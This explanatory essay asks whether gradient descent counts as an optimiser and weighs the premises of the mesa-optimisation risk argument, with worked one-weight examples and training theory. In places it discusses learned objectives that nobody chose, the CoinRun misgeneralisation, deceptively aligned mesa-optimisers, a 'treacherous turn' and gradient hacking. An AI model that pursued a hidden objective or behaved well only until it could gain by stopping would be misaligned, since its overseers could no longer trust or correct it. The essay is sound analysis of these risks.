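# Is gradient descent an optimiser, and what would that imply about the risk of learned optimisers?

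## How training works and where the dispute lies

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. It starts with a network that does its task badly and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it in whatever direction improves the network's score. Textbooks classify this as optimisation, and people often describe it as a search through the possible settings of those numbers for one that scores well.

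Writers on AI safety disagree about what that description implies. Some infer that such a powerful search may find networks that run searches of their own, in pursuit of objectives that nobody chose. Others reject this inference. They point out that gradient descent is itself an optimiser and harms nobody, or they argue that the warning relies on a comparison with natural selection, which works too differently from gradient descent for the comparison to hold.

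### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a great many simple operations. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour photograph of 100 × 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The answer depends on the network's parameters, or weights, which are numbers inside the network. A programmer chooses the general form of the function, and training adjusts the parameters. Hanada remarks that this is conceptually the same as fitting a line through points on a graph, except that a line has two parameters and a modern language model has billions. The parameter space is the set of all possible parameter settings.

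Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a single number that says how badly the network does on its training data, and the gradient gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss rises as that parameter goes up. If the slope is positive, the parameter should go down, and the other way about. For one parameter *w* the whole procedure is a single line, which Imperial College London's *Introduction to Deep Learning with PyTorch* gives with slightly different letters:

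new *w* = *w* − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number set beforehand that controls the step size. A network with a billion parameters has a billion slopes, and each step changes every parameter at once.

The smallest possible example has one weight and one data point. The model is *y* = *wx*, and the data point has *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, so the right weight is obviously 3. The model's prediction is 2*w*, the loss is the squared error (2*w* − 6)², and a little calculus gives the gradient as 8*w* − 24. Start at *w* = 0 with η = 0.05:

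| Step | *w* | Prediction | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12.96 | −14.4 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 | −8.64 |

Each step covers 40% of the distance that remains between *w* and 3, so the steps shrink as the loss falls.

*An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) warns that too high a learning rate causes oscillation or divergence, and too low a rate makes training extremely slow. With a learning rate of η = 0.25, the weight jumps from 0 to 6 and back to 0 forever. With η = 0.3, it goes to 7.2, then to −2.88, then further out each time. With η = 0.001, it needs about 86 steps to cover half the distance. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives a guarantee that, for small enough steps, the loss goes down, or stays the same where the slope is zero. A small change in *w* changes the loss by roughly the gradient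 times that change. Since the change in *w* is −η × gradient, the loss changes by about −η × gradient², which is never positive.

Deep learning practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Gradient Descent* notes. They mostly use stochastic versions, which estimate the gradient at each step from a sample of the data. Many also use refinements such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. These are small variations on the gradient descent rule, and according to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, such variations account for almost all training in the field.

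### When the score is a reward

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for each input but a person or program can grade what the network does. Training tries to raise a reward instead of lowering a loss, but the parameters still change by gradients. The methods that developers most often apply to language models after the first round of training on text are policy gradient methods, which *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes as gradient *ascent* on the expected reward, meaning that the update adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. The network produces an answer, the answer is graded, and the update multiplies the direction in parameter space that would make that answer more likely by a number for how good it was, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A positive number makes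 the answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, this amounts to the ordinary loss on the network's own outputs with each output weighted by its reward, according to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). Policy gradient methods usually also subtract a baseline from the reward. If the baseline is 0.5, an answer with reward 0.9 counts for +0.4 and an answer with reward 0.2 counts for −0.3.

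### Base optimisers and learned optimisers

Most of the dispute's vocabulary comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training procedure the base optimiser, and the criterion by which it scores networks (the loss, or in reinforcement learning the expected reward) the base objective. They consider the possibility that the trained network is also an optimiser, which for them means, roughly, that it searches through options for ones that score high. For instance, a network that steers a robot might predict the outcomes of several routes and take the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, using *mesa* to mean "below", as the opposite of *meta*, "above". A plainer term is "learned optimiser". The criterion by which the network ranks its options is its mesa-objective, or learned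 objective.

Programmers write down the base objective but not the learned objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training. Once training stops, the base objective no longer influences what the network does, and if the network is a learned optimiser, it acts according to its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe the learned optimiser as the network itself, running a particular type of algorithm, and warn against picturing it as a little agent inside the network.

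Their illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. An agent whose objective is "reach a door" and an agent whose objective is "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards, and further training on the same mazes will not separate them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may go to a blue door, get lost, or navigate skilfully to a red object. In the last case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze, but its objective is the wrong one.

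Machine learning practitioners have long known about a milder version of this problem. Hanada's cat-and-dog classifier could memorise its training photographs and still fail on new ones, which is why practitioners hold back some data for testing. But testing on more mazes with red doors would not reveal which objective the maze agent had learned. Hubinger made this point in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, using a green arrow instead of red doors. He said that when two objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the implicit bias of the training process determines which one the model learns. Implicit bias is the tendency of training to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

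Something very like the maze thought experiment has happened. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoinRun, a video game in which agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agents dodged the obstacles competently, ignored the coin and ran to the end. This shows that training can instil the wrong target, but it doesn't show that the agents were learned optimisers, because an agent with a fixed habit of running right would do the same thing without comparing any options.

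Machine learning researchers also use "learned optimiser" in a different sense, for an update rule that is itself produced by training. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a small network to compute weight updates in place of Adam. The training took 4.5 hours on a graphics processor and used 8 × 8 images. They then used the resulting update rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the one-weight example, Celo2 would replace the gradient term, while a person would still set η. Celo2 updates the network being trained, and its designers chose what it should minimise. The safety dispute concerns optimisers that arise inside the trained network without anyone having intended them.

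### The two inferences, premise by premise

The inference from powerful training to learned optimisers needs at least five premises.

1. Training is a powerful search through parameter space for networks that score well.
2. At some points in that space, the network is itself an optimiser.
3. On hard and varied tasks, such networks score well and have a compact description, and training tends towards networks with both properties.
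4. Training can arrive at such a network by small steps, most of which improve the score.
5. The score depends only on behaviour in training, and many different learned objectives would produce the same behaviour there.

Therefore, sufficiently capable training should produce learned optimisers with objectives that nobody chose.

Premise 1 does not by itself imply that a trained model searches for anything. Gradient descent found *w* = 3 in the example above, but the finished model only multiplies its input by 3. The argument therefore depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. On AXRP, Hubinger supported premise 3 by arguing that search generalises well and is a relatively simple procedure. Pierucci and colleagues expand this into three pressures: limited resources favour compact algorithms over lookup tables, varied environments favour algorithms that can adapt to new situations, and some tasks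 require planning. They conclude that learned optimisers are "likely in capable systems". But these arguments concern what training should favour, rather than what has been observed in networks. Hubinger and colleagues were much more cautious in the 2019 paper, calling their work "still only speculative", and they thought that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. They also gave a reason to expect many models of that period not to be optimisers: developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours a network of well-tuned heuristics over one that searches afresh each time.

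On premise 5, *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an explainer for general readers, goes further than the maze example. It argues that gradient descent doesn't "know" its own objective and so will settle on the first thing it finds that does a halfway decent job, which means that learned objectives should *usually* differ from the base objective. That seems too quick, because gradient descent keeps changing the parameters for as long as the loss has a slope. If the training mazes included a few blue doors, an agent that heads for red things would start losing reward. The mismatch persists only where the training data don't penalise it.

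Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is only that such networks would exist. A warning about harm needs one more:

6. At least some of these networks choose their actions by the effects those actions will have on the world.

The reassuring inference comes in two versions. One starts from gradient descent itself:

7. Gradient descent is an optimiser.
8. Gradient descent is harmless. It has no model of the world and makes no plans; it only changes parameters.
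9. A search inside a trained network would be harmless in the same way, because it would look for the best answer to a limited problem and not for the best way to change the world.

Therefore, learned optimisers could be common and the concern would still be weaker than it looks.

A version of premise 9 appears in *thoughts on dangerous learned optimization*, a blog post whose author admits to being confused about the subject. The post distinguishes pursuing a goal in the world from running a search as part of a task, which it treats as harmless. Its examples of such searches include finding the largest number in a list and using gradient descent to minimise a function. The distinction looks sound, but premises 7 and 8 do very little to support premise 9. They show that *some* optimisers are harmless, which is not in dispute, and Hubinger and colleagues had already cautioned that the safety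 properties of a base optimiser may not transfer to what it produces. The post's author also expects goal pursuit to arise much more readily under reinforcement learning than under text prediction alone, and concedes that developers can train language models with reinforcement learning too. Developers now do so routinely, so by this reasoning the argument is less reassuring than it once was.

The other version starts from evolution:

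10. The best-known case of a search process producing optimisers with a different objective is natural selection, which selected for the spread of genes and produced people, who mostly want other things.
11. That outcome depended on features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks.

Therefore, the case of evolution gives little reason to expect the same from gradient descent.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay, makes this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. How much the argument would weaken the first inference depends on which features are missing. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, so the inference could still rest on their other arguments. But it would be weaker if the missing features were the ones that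 made inner search useful, or reachable, in animals.

The several kinds of evidence bear on different premises:

| Evidence | Premises | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of "optimiser" | 2, 7 | Whether a trained network, or gradient descent itself, qualifies |
| Mathematics of gradient descent | 1 | What the search actually minimises |
| Comparison with natural selection | 10, 11 | Whether the differences matter for inner search |
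| Theoretical arguments about training | 3, 4 | Whether inner search pays off, and whether small steps lead to it |
| Experiments that replace gradient descent | 3, 11 | Whether a preference for simple networks comes from gradient descent at all |
| Experiments that look inside networks | 2, 9 | Whether inner search occurs, and what it works on |
| Analysis of the training loop | 8 | Whether training can itself affect the world |
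| Reports on recent models | 5, 6 | Which objectives training instils, and whether models act on them |

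## What counts as an optimiser, and whether gradient descent qualifies

Both inferences assume that "optimiser" has an agreed meaning. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, says that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it but have struggled to define it, and it lists finding a definition among the group's core research problems. Four proposals are relevant to this dispute. They more or less agree that an ordinary training run counts, but they differ on thermostats, image classifiers and bottle caps. Those differences matter for the question of what goes on inside a trained network.

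### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. They count gradient descent as an optimiser because it searches through possible parameter settings and improves them with respect to an objective. Planning algorithms also qualify because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap, an example for which they cite Daniel Filan, doesn't qualify. It holds the water in, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers generally don't optimise for anything themselves.

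Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and its behaviour doesn't settle the question. Suppose two programs direct a robot through the same fifty mazes. One works out the length of every route and returns the shortest. The other looks up the route in a table that somebody computed beforehand. Both give the same directions in all fifty mazes, but only the first is an optimiser, because it compares routes. Someone watching the robot couldn't tell which program it was running, at least until it entered a maze that isn't in the table.

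A test based only on behaviour would use what people can observe, but it needs a further condition to exclude trivial cases, because everything maximises something. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's *behavioural objective* as, roughly, the objective that an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has one, which scores 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else. The cap gets full marks in every situation, but we learn nothing about bottle caps from that.

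A structural test can only be applied by someone who knows the structure. That is easy for gradient descent, because people wrote the code, but hard for a trained network, whose algorithm nobody wrote and has to be worked out from a very long list of numbers. In February 2025, Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally), posed part of this difficulty as an open question, asking whether we can infer the search space of a local optimiser. On AXRP, Hubinger said that optimisation is hard to define and described the paper's definition as very mechanistic.

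### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), concerns results. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that actually happened, and divide by the total number. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target that the process hit. To get a figure in bits, take the logarithm of the inverse:

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

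If there are 1,024 configurations and the result is among the best 4, the figure is log₂(1024 ÷ 4) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target set, so the figure would be 10 bits for hitting the single best configuration and 1 bit for landing among the best 512.

For continuous quantities, lengths or volumes replace the counting, so the measure applies to the one-weight model of the previous section, where the right weight was 3 and training started from 0. After two steps the weight was 1.92. The weights at least as good as that are the ones no further from 3, which run from 1.92 to 4.08, a stretch of length 2.16. How many bits that is worth depends on the range of weights we allow:

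| Step | *w* | Length of the stretch at least as good | Bits, if *w* can be −10 to 10 | Bits, if *w* can be −1,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.74 | 8.38 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.47 | 9.12 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 2.16 | 3.21 | 9.85 |

The totals are fairly arbitrary. The starting weight scores 8.38 bits in the last column before any training, because most weights between −1,000 and 1,000 are much worse. But the gain is about 0.74 bits a step in both columns, because each step shrinks the stretch to 60% of its length. So gradient descent does measurable optimisation in this example, and it makes sense to measure it as the gain from a starting point.

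A later rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power* on the same forum includes that kind of baseline, summarising the idea as how improbable it would be for the goal to come about without the process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, also assumes a default probability distribution, which can represent what we would expect if nobody acted.

Even with a baseline, many kinds of system score highly on this measure. Ten photographs of cats and dogs can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so an image classifier that gets all ten right scores 10 bits against a baseline of coin tosses. With one mistake it scores log₂(1024 ÷ 11), about 6.5 bits, since eleven labellings are at least that good. A bottle cap also scores well if the baseline is a tipped bottle without one. Bits measure how far an outcome is from what would otherwise have happened, and a system can produce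 unlikely good outcomes by searching, by following a well-tuned rule, or simply by having the right shape. The dispute about learned optimisers is about how networks arrive at their outputs, so bits are the wrong measure for it.

### Trying again, or getting one attempt

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, argues that "optimiser" covers two rather different things. A *selection* process repeatedly constructs a candidate and gets feedback on how good it is, then outputs one of the candidates. It can try any candidate at any time, an early trial doesn't change how good later candidates are, and only the final output matters. A *control* process gets one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust its course but can't fly several paths and keep the best. Every adjustment matters because it changes which adjustments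 are possible afterwards.

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski doubts that this is the right place to draw the line. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. Because it compares no alternatives, it would have no goal under this definition, which is an odd conclusion. Plants are another difficult case. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants merely carry out heuristics. Demski describes them as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, though they have no target written down anywhere that we can see.

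A selection process can also contain a control process, and vice versa. Playing chess is a control problem because a program can't take a move back, but the program chooses each move by selection, evaluating many possible moves separately. Engineers who train a network in a simulator to steer a robot are using selection to make a controller. Any clever search also involves a control problem, since each evaluation uses computing time and the algorithm has to choose well what to try next.

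Demski puts stochastic gradient descent firmly on the selection side, since it usually doesn't matter if the network is useless for the first million steps, as long as it ends up good. But training can make a network much worse before it gets better, and if a company ran gradient descent directly on a network that was serving visitors to its website, each bad stretch would harm the company. The update rule would be the same, but its user would care about each step, as one does with a controller. Demski considers defining the distinction by whether performance at each step matters, but decides against it because natural selection is clearly selection and yet happens live, with real organisms. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system, and Demski admits to still being confused.

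### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from any starting point in a much broader region (the "basin") and despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the engine of the change and the thing being changed, so Flint does not look for a separate optimiser. He notes that mathematicians who study dynamical systems call such targets *attractors*.

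A thermostat and its room pass easily, because if someone opens a window, the temperature drops and then recovers. A bottle with a cap doesn't pass, because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle.

Whether gradient descent qualifies as an optimising system in the one-weight model depends on the learning rate, η. Each step multiplies the distance between *w* and 3 by 1 − 8η. With η = 0.05, the factor is 0.6. If somebody interrupts training and sets *w* to 10, the distance shrinks from 7 to 4.2 to 2.52 and continues towards zero, so training recovers from the disturbance. The factor is −1 at η = 0.25 and −1.4 at η = 0.3, which is why the weight never settled at those rates in the previous section. With the same update rule, loss and data, gradient descent is therefore an optimising system only when the learning rate is between 0 and 0.25.

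Flint's definition is stricter than the structural one in this respect. A gradient descent program with η = 0.3 still has an explicit objective and still steps through parameter settings, so under the structural definition it is reasonable to call it a poor optimiser, whereas under Flint's no optimisation occurs.

The definition is looser in other ways. On a plain reading, it includes a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, though few people would be concerned about a marble's objectives. It is also unclear how much smaller the target set must be than the basin, the set of starting points. A process that can end up in any configuration except one has a target set technically smaller than its basin, but calling that optimisation seems silly.

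### Six systems compared

The table applies the four proposals to six systems. The second row is the update rule on its own, as it exists in a software library before a programmer specifies what to minimise.

| System | Inner search with an explicit objective? | Bits | Selection or control? | Returns to a small target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with a fixed loss | Yes | Gains bits as the loss falls | Selection | Yes, if the steps are small enough |
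| The update rule with no loss supplied | No, there is no objective | Undefined, since nothing ranks the outcomes | Neither yet | No, nothing moves |
| Image classifier | Generally no | 10 for ten correct cat-or-dog labels | Neither | No |
| Route planner | Yes | 10 for the best of 1,024 routes | Selection, often in the service of control | Only together with a vehicle that follows the route and replans |
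| Thermostat | No, it applies a rule | Some, for keeping a room near one temperature | Control | Yes, together with the room |
| Bottle cap | No | Some, for keeping water in | Neither | No |

Only gradient descent with a fixed loss does well in every column, which may be why people seldom argue about whether it is an optimiser. But its entry in the first column deserves a closer look, for two reasons.

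### Whether a slope amounts to a search

The word "search" suggests looking at several options and choosing among them, which gradient descent never does. At each step it has one parameter setting, computes the slope of the loss there, and moves. It doesn't check that the new setting is better than the old one, so the loss can keep rising indefinitely when the learning rate is too high. An algorithm that compared options would, for example, try *w* = 0.01 and *w* = −0.01 and keep whichever had the lower loss.

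However, the gradient contains the comparison in another form. In the one-weight model the loss is (2*w* − 6)², so it is 35.7604 at *w* = 0.01 and 36.2404 at *w* = −0.01. Dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the points gives −0.48 ÷ 0.02 = −24, which is exactly the gradient that calculus gave at *w* = 0. The slope at a point shows how the nearby alternatives compare, without anyone having to evaluate them. For a single weight this saves almost no computation. For a network with a billion parameters, trying a small change to each would take a billion extra evaluations, whereas the standard method for computing gradients finds all billion slopes with only a few times the computation of one evaluation.

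The saving is even larger compared with searching the whole space. If each of 1,000 parameters could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, too many for any computer to list. Gradient descent might visit a few thousand settings and reach a good one. It uses the local slope to decide which way to move at each step, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best setting.

Demski treats restrictions of this kind as a matter of efficiency. A local search tries only small modifications of the current candidate, but the other candidates remain available. Demski compares the step-by-step choice of where to go next to a controller working inside the search. Stochastic gradient descent judges each parameter setting on a sample of the data, but this imperfect feedback doesn't disqualify it as an optimiser. Chess programs also rely on rough evaluations, because they can't play every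 game out to the end.

"Search" seems a fair word for gradient descent, so long as it includes improving one candidate repeatedly. If search requires comparing candidates side by side, then gradient descent isn't an optimiser in the sense of the 2019 paper, though Hubinger and colleagues plainly intend it to be one. The looser definition then has to apply inside trained networks as well. A network that took a rough plan and improved it a little in each layer would be searching in the same way as gradient descent, even if an investigator never found it holding two plans at once. A network that evaluates several candidates and returns the best is the clearest case of a learned optimiser, but it may not be the only one.

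Some methods find the best answer without searching for it. In the example, setting the gradient, 8*w* − 24, to zero and solving for *w* takes one line of algebra and gives the best weight, exactly 3. Measured in bits, this method does at least as well as any amount of gradient descent. But it doesn't look through candidate weights, and calling it a search would remove the distinction between searching for an answer and calculating one.

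### An objective has to come from somewhere

The other difficulty is that the update rule has no objective of its own and minimises whatever objective it is given. We can write gradient descent as a function GD(*f*, *o*), where *f* is the thing to be optimised and *o* is the objective. In the one-weight model, the data point *x* = 2, *y* = 6 leads to a weight of 3. Changing the data point to *x* = 2, *y* = 10 changes the objective, and the same rule then leads to a weight of 5.

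If we fix the objective, we get a function of one argument, GD*ₒ*(*f*), which takes a network and improves it by that objective. This function is what runs during training, and it is what has a base objective. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* writes the base objective as a function that takes the network's parameters and returns a number, with all the training data built in. The data are part of the objective just as much as the loss formula is, since the ranking of parameter settings would change with different data.

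None of this undermines premise 7, because people who call gradient descent an optimiser nearly always mean a training run with a definite loss, which qualifies as an optimiser. The distinction matters more when applied to the trained network.

Readers of the 2019 paper have argued about this using GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, as the test case. One side holds that GPT-4 is an optimiser in the same way that gradient descent is. It will more or less optimise something when prompted to, and otherwise it usually optimises nothing. They argue that if this disqualified GPT-4, it would also disqualify gradient descent, which does nothing until somebody supplies a function. The other side accepts the comparison but concludes that neither GPT-4 nor gradient descent without a fixed objective is an optimiser in the paper's sense. When Hubinger and colleagues speak of "the mesa-objective",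 they assume that the trained network resembles GD*ₒ*, which has a fixed objective. That assumption is far from obvious for a model that takes its objective from each new prompt.

The second side has the stronger argument on the point that matters for safety, though the definition's wording partly supports the first. The definition requires an explicitly represented objective but sets no minimum for how long the system must have had it, so a model together with a prompt might well qualify for the length of one conversation. But the concern about learned optimisers was about objectives that nobody chose, and somebody chose the prompt. Showing that a model has a learned objective, and not just that it can optimise, requires evidence that some criterion stays the same from one request to the next.

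A system can also take some objectives from its instructions and others from its training. For example, a navigation program might go wherever the driver asks but always avoid toll roads, because toll roads happened to be slow in its training data. Anyone who checked only whether it reached the right address would wrongly conclude that it had no objective of its own. A language model that follows instructions could likewise have fixed preferences about *how* to carry them out, and these would be learned objectives in every sense that the argument requires.

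The opposite case is a program whose objective is so fixed that it no longer appears in the code. With η = 0.05, the update for the one-weight model is *w* − 0.05 × (8*w* − 24), which simplifies to 0.6*w* + 1.2. A program that starts from 0 and repeatedly multiplies by 0.6 and adds 1.2 produces the same values as gradient descent from that starting point (1.2, then 1.92, and so on), but it contains no loss, gradient or data. A new data point can make the original program converge to 5 instead of 3, but making the short program do so requires changing the 1.2 in its code to 2.

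The short program is an optimiser under Flint's definition, since every starting point leads to 3. It is not one under a strict reading of the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, because nothing in the program represents an objective. Some readers of the 2019 paper would add the requirement that a search counts as an optimiser only if one can give it a different target without rebuilding it. This usefully separates the two programs here, but it is harder to apply to networks. If changing one parameter out of a billion redirects the computation, the network is surely retargetable. If it takes changes to half of them, one has arguably built a different network, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between these cases.

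### What follows from calling gradient descent an optimiser

Premise 7 is therefore true for gradient descent with a fixed loss. It implies only that training tends to move the parameters towards settings that score well, subject to questions about how faithfully real training lowers the loss. It implies nothing about the algorithm inside the finished network, which is the subject of premise 2. A selection process can produce a controller, a lookup table, a planner or a bottle cap, as Demski's examples and the engineer's cap illustrate.

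One optimiser being safe or dangerous does not mean that another will be. A route planner and a guided missile each count as an optimiser under some definition, but the damage they can do depends on what they are connected to. Even a network that sorts a list by comparing possible orders would fully meet the 2019 definition.

Hubinger and colleagues knew that their definition might not pick out exactly the systems worth worrying about. They were concerned about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that inner search would be enough to produce coherent objectives. In a footnote, they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

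Demski suggests that a trained network could be severely misaligned without any inner search, because it could steer powerfully towards the wrong outcome as a control process. However, Demski expects that such a network would not explicitly plan a "treacherous turn", a period of good behaviour that ends once the system can gain by dropping it. That kind of deception seems to require a system to consider what would happen if it acted otherwise. Demski cautions that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

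On whether search is enough to make a system an optimiser, a commenter on *Selection vs Control* points out that a search always runs inside some model of the world, which may be wrong. A robot with an outdated map can compare many routes, choose the best by an explicit criterion and drive into a wall. It passes the structural test for an optimiser but achieves nothing an observer would recognise as its goal. An investigator who finds search inside a network therefore still has to establish what the search ranks and whether its results hold in the real world. If there is no search, the investigator still has to check whether the network steers towards some outcome by other means.

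## What the mathematics says gradient descent minimises

Calling gradient descent an optimiser of the loss doesn't settle whether a training run lowers the loss, or by how much. That depends on the learning rate, in ways theorists didn't expect.

### How small the steps have to be

We saw earlier that the loss falls if the steps are small enough. The *descent lemma* puts a figure on "small enough". It needs one more quantity, the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the parameters change. Suppose the curvature is never more than L. Then every step that uses all the training data obeys

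new loss ≤ old loss − η × (1 − ηL/2) × ‖gradient‖²

Here ‖gradient‖ is the length of the gradient: square all the slopes, add them up and take the square root.

The formula starts with a drop of η‖gradient‖² and subtracts a correction, because the slope changes during the step. The correction is at most (L/2)η²‖gradient‖², which is smaller than the drop whenever η is below 2/L. Mark Schmidt's tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) adds that η = 1/L gives the largest guaranteed drop.

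In the one-weight example the slope, 8*w* − 24, rises by 8 for each unit of *w*, so L = 8 and the lemma gives the limit we found earlier, 2/8 = 0.25. One step from *w* = 0, where the loss is 36, gives:

| η | *w* after one step | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 12.96 |
| 0.125 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 70.56 |

The curvature here is the same everywhere, so the lemma gives these losses exactly. For η = 0.3, it gives 36 − 0.3 × (1 − 1.2) × 576 = 70.56.

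The lemma is harder to apply to neural networks, because they multiply weights together. The simplest case replaces *w* with a product of two weights, *a* and *b*, so that the prediction is 2*ab* and the loss is (2*ab* − 6)². Any pair with *ab* = 3 now fits the data perfectly. At such a pair, the curvature in the most strongly curved direction, usually called the *sharpness*, is 8(*a*² + *b*²). This is 48 if both weights are √3, 80 if they are 1 and 3, and about 80,000 if they are 100 and 0.03. The sharpness has no upper limit, so no fixed learning rate satisfies the lemma everywhere. Schmidt's tutorial makes the same point about neural networks in general, for which L is infinite and one can use only the curvature near the current weights.

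### A zero slope is not the lowest loss

If training stays within the limit, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of ‖gradient‖². The loss can't go below zero, so the total of these drops is finite, and the gradient must shrink towards zero. If the loss is *convex* (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), the gradient is zero only at the bottom, so gradient descent approaches the lowest possible loss.

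The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the guarantee is much weaker. The gradient is also zero at the bottom of a shallow dip and at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The two-weight model has a saddle point at *a* = *b* = 0, where both slopes are zero and the loss is 36, no better than that of the untrained one-weight model. No theorem of this kind guarantees that gradient descent will find the best network. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that theorists accept a weaker guarantee because finding the lowest point of a non-convex function is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

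Saddles are a smaller problem than dips. If the two-weight model starts at *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and takes small steps, it goes to the saddle and stops. If it starts at *b* = −0.99 instead, it passes near the saddle, moves away and ends up with *ab* = 3. Only starting points with *a* = −*b* exactly lead to the saddle. These points form a line, and a random starting point has zero probability of lying on it. The argument is easy here because the loss curves downwards in one direction at the saddle. With three weights multiplied together, the loss at zero is flat to second order in every direction, and the standard proof fails. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves a similar zero-probability result for some of these harder saddles, but its broader application to linear networks (those that only multiply and add) depends on a conjecture.

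### The loss that small steps follow

Even well below the limit, gradient descent does not follow the slope of the loss exactly. It computes the slope at the start of each step and then moves in a straight line, while the true downhill path bends. Mathematicians call the true path *gradient flow*, and gradient descent would follow it if its steps were infinitely small.

Barrett and Dherin, in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), asked which smooth path gradient descent follows more closely. Their answer is the gradient flow of a slightly different loss:

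modified loss = loss + (η/4) × ‖gradient‖²

The extra term in the modified loss penalises points where the original loss is steep. The error in one step is of order η³ for the modified loss and η² for the original, so halving the learning rate η cuts the error to about an eighth for the modified loss and about a quarter for the original.

We can check this in the one-weight model. The original loss is 4(*w* − 3)², and with η = 0.05 the modified loss is 4.8(*w* − 3)². From *w* = 0, gradient descent's first step goes to 1.2. In the same amount of time, gradient flow reaches 0.99 on the original loss and 1.14 on the modified loss, so using the modified loss removes most of the discrepancy.

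So it is fair to describe gradient descent with small steps as approximately minimising the modified loss, as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) does. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to training on samples of the data, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends it to Adam.

The penalty doesn't change which networks are best, though. Where the loss is lowest, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too, and any network with the lowest possible loss also has the lowest possible modified loss. The penalty changes the route training takes, and therefore which of several equally good networks it reaches. In the two-weight model, the penalty is 4η × loss × (*a*² + *b*²). Among pairs with the same product, it favours pairs of similar size.

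The approximation also fails at large learning rates. With η = 0.3, the modified loss predicts that *w* moves smoothly from 0 to about 2.98 in the time of one step, but *w* actually jumps to 7.2.

### Training at the edge of stability

That failure would hardly matter if practitioners kept the learning rate safely below 2/sharpness. For a long time, theorists mostly assumed that successful training did this. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested the assumption by training networks using all the data at every step and measuring the sharpness throughout.

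The sharpness almost always kept rising while it was below 2/η. When it crossed 2/η, the parameters started to swing back and forth along the most curved direction, a little further each time, until the loss jumped. A quadratic loss like that of the one-weight model would then grow without limit, but the networks' sharpness stopped rising and stayed at or just above 2/η for the rest of training, while their loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. The pattern appeared in eleven architectures trained on 5,000 small images, in standard image networks trained on the full set of images, and in a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained on text.

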